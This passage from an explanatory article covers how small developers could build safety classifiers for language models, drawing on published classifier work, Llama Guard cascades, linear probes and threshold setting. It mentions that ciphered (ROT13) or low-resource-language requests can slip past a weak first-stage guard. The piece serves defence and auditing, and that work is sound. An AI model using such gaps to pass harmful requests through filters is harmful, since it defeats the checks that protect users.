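Of the developers' classifiers, OpenAI's larger model is the closest match to an open guard model, because it resembles gpt-oss-safeguard. But the version behind GPT-6 Astra is specially trained on OpenAI's own list of threats, so a good score for one wouldn't mean the other would also score well.

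### What a small developer could copy

Most of the method doesn't require Claude. A developer can write rules for permitted and forbidden content, gather examples of both, and apply the same translations and encodings to each. Public safety datasets, such as the one behind PolyGuard, can supply labelled examples, so the developer doesn't need to generate harmful text with a model that lacks refusal training. Keeping some transformations out of training, as Sharma and colleagues did, gives a fairer test of how the guard handles unfamiliar ones.

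Giving the guard both the request and the reply is even easier, since Llama Guard already accepts a whole conversation. The guard still has to be able to read the text. Including the reply won't enable Llama Guard 3 to decode a request in ROT13, although it may detect a harmful reply in plain English.

In a cascade with Llama Guard 3 as the first check, almost no ciphered requests would reach the stronger model. The developer should therefore add a filter that also sends unusual text to the stronger model, and a separate language detector that does the same for messages in low-resource languages.

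Developers who run their own open model can also add a probe. The formulas for averaging and weighting the scores are public, and training a linear probe takes little computing power. Cunningham and colleagues found it faster to recompute the activations during training than to store them, which also means a small team doesn't have to buy much storage.

Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds for several of their classifiers so that they flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. A small developer can do the same, but the threshold needs a separate check on harmless encoded and translated text. The software around the guard would also be worth testing, to confirm that it stops a blocked reply.

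Anthropic doesn't release its classifiers' weights, and Sharma and colleagues left some details out of their paper to protect the system. This makes attacks harder, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how the classifiers treat encoded text. The companies could allow such a check without releasing anything. OpenAI already tells its private red-teamers which stage blocked a request. With the same access, independent researchers could send matched harmful and harmless requests through the classifiers in each cipher and language.
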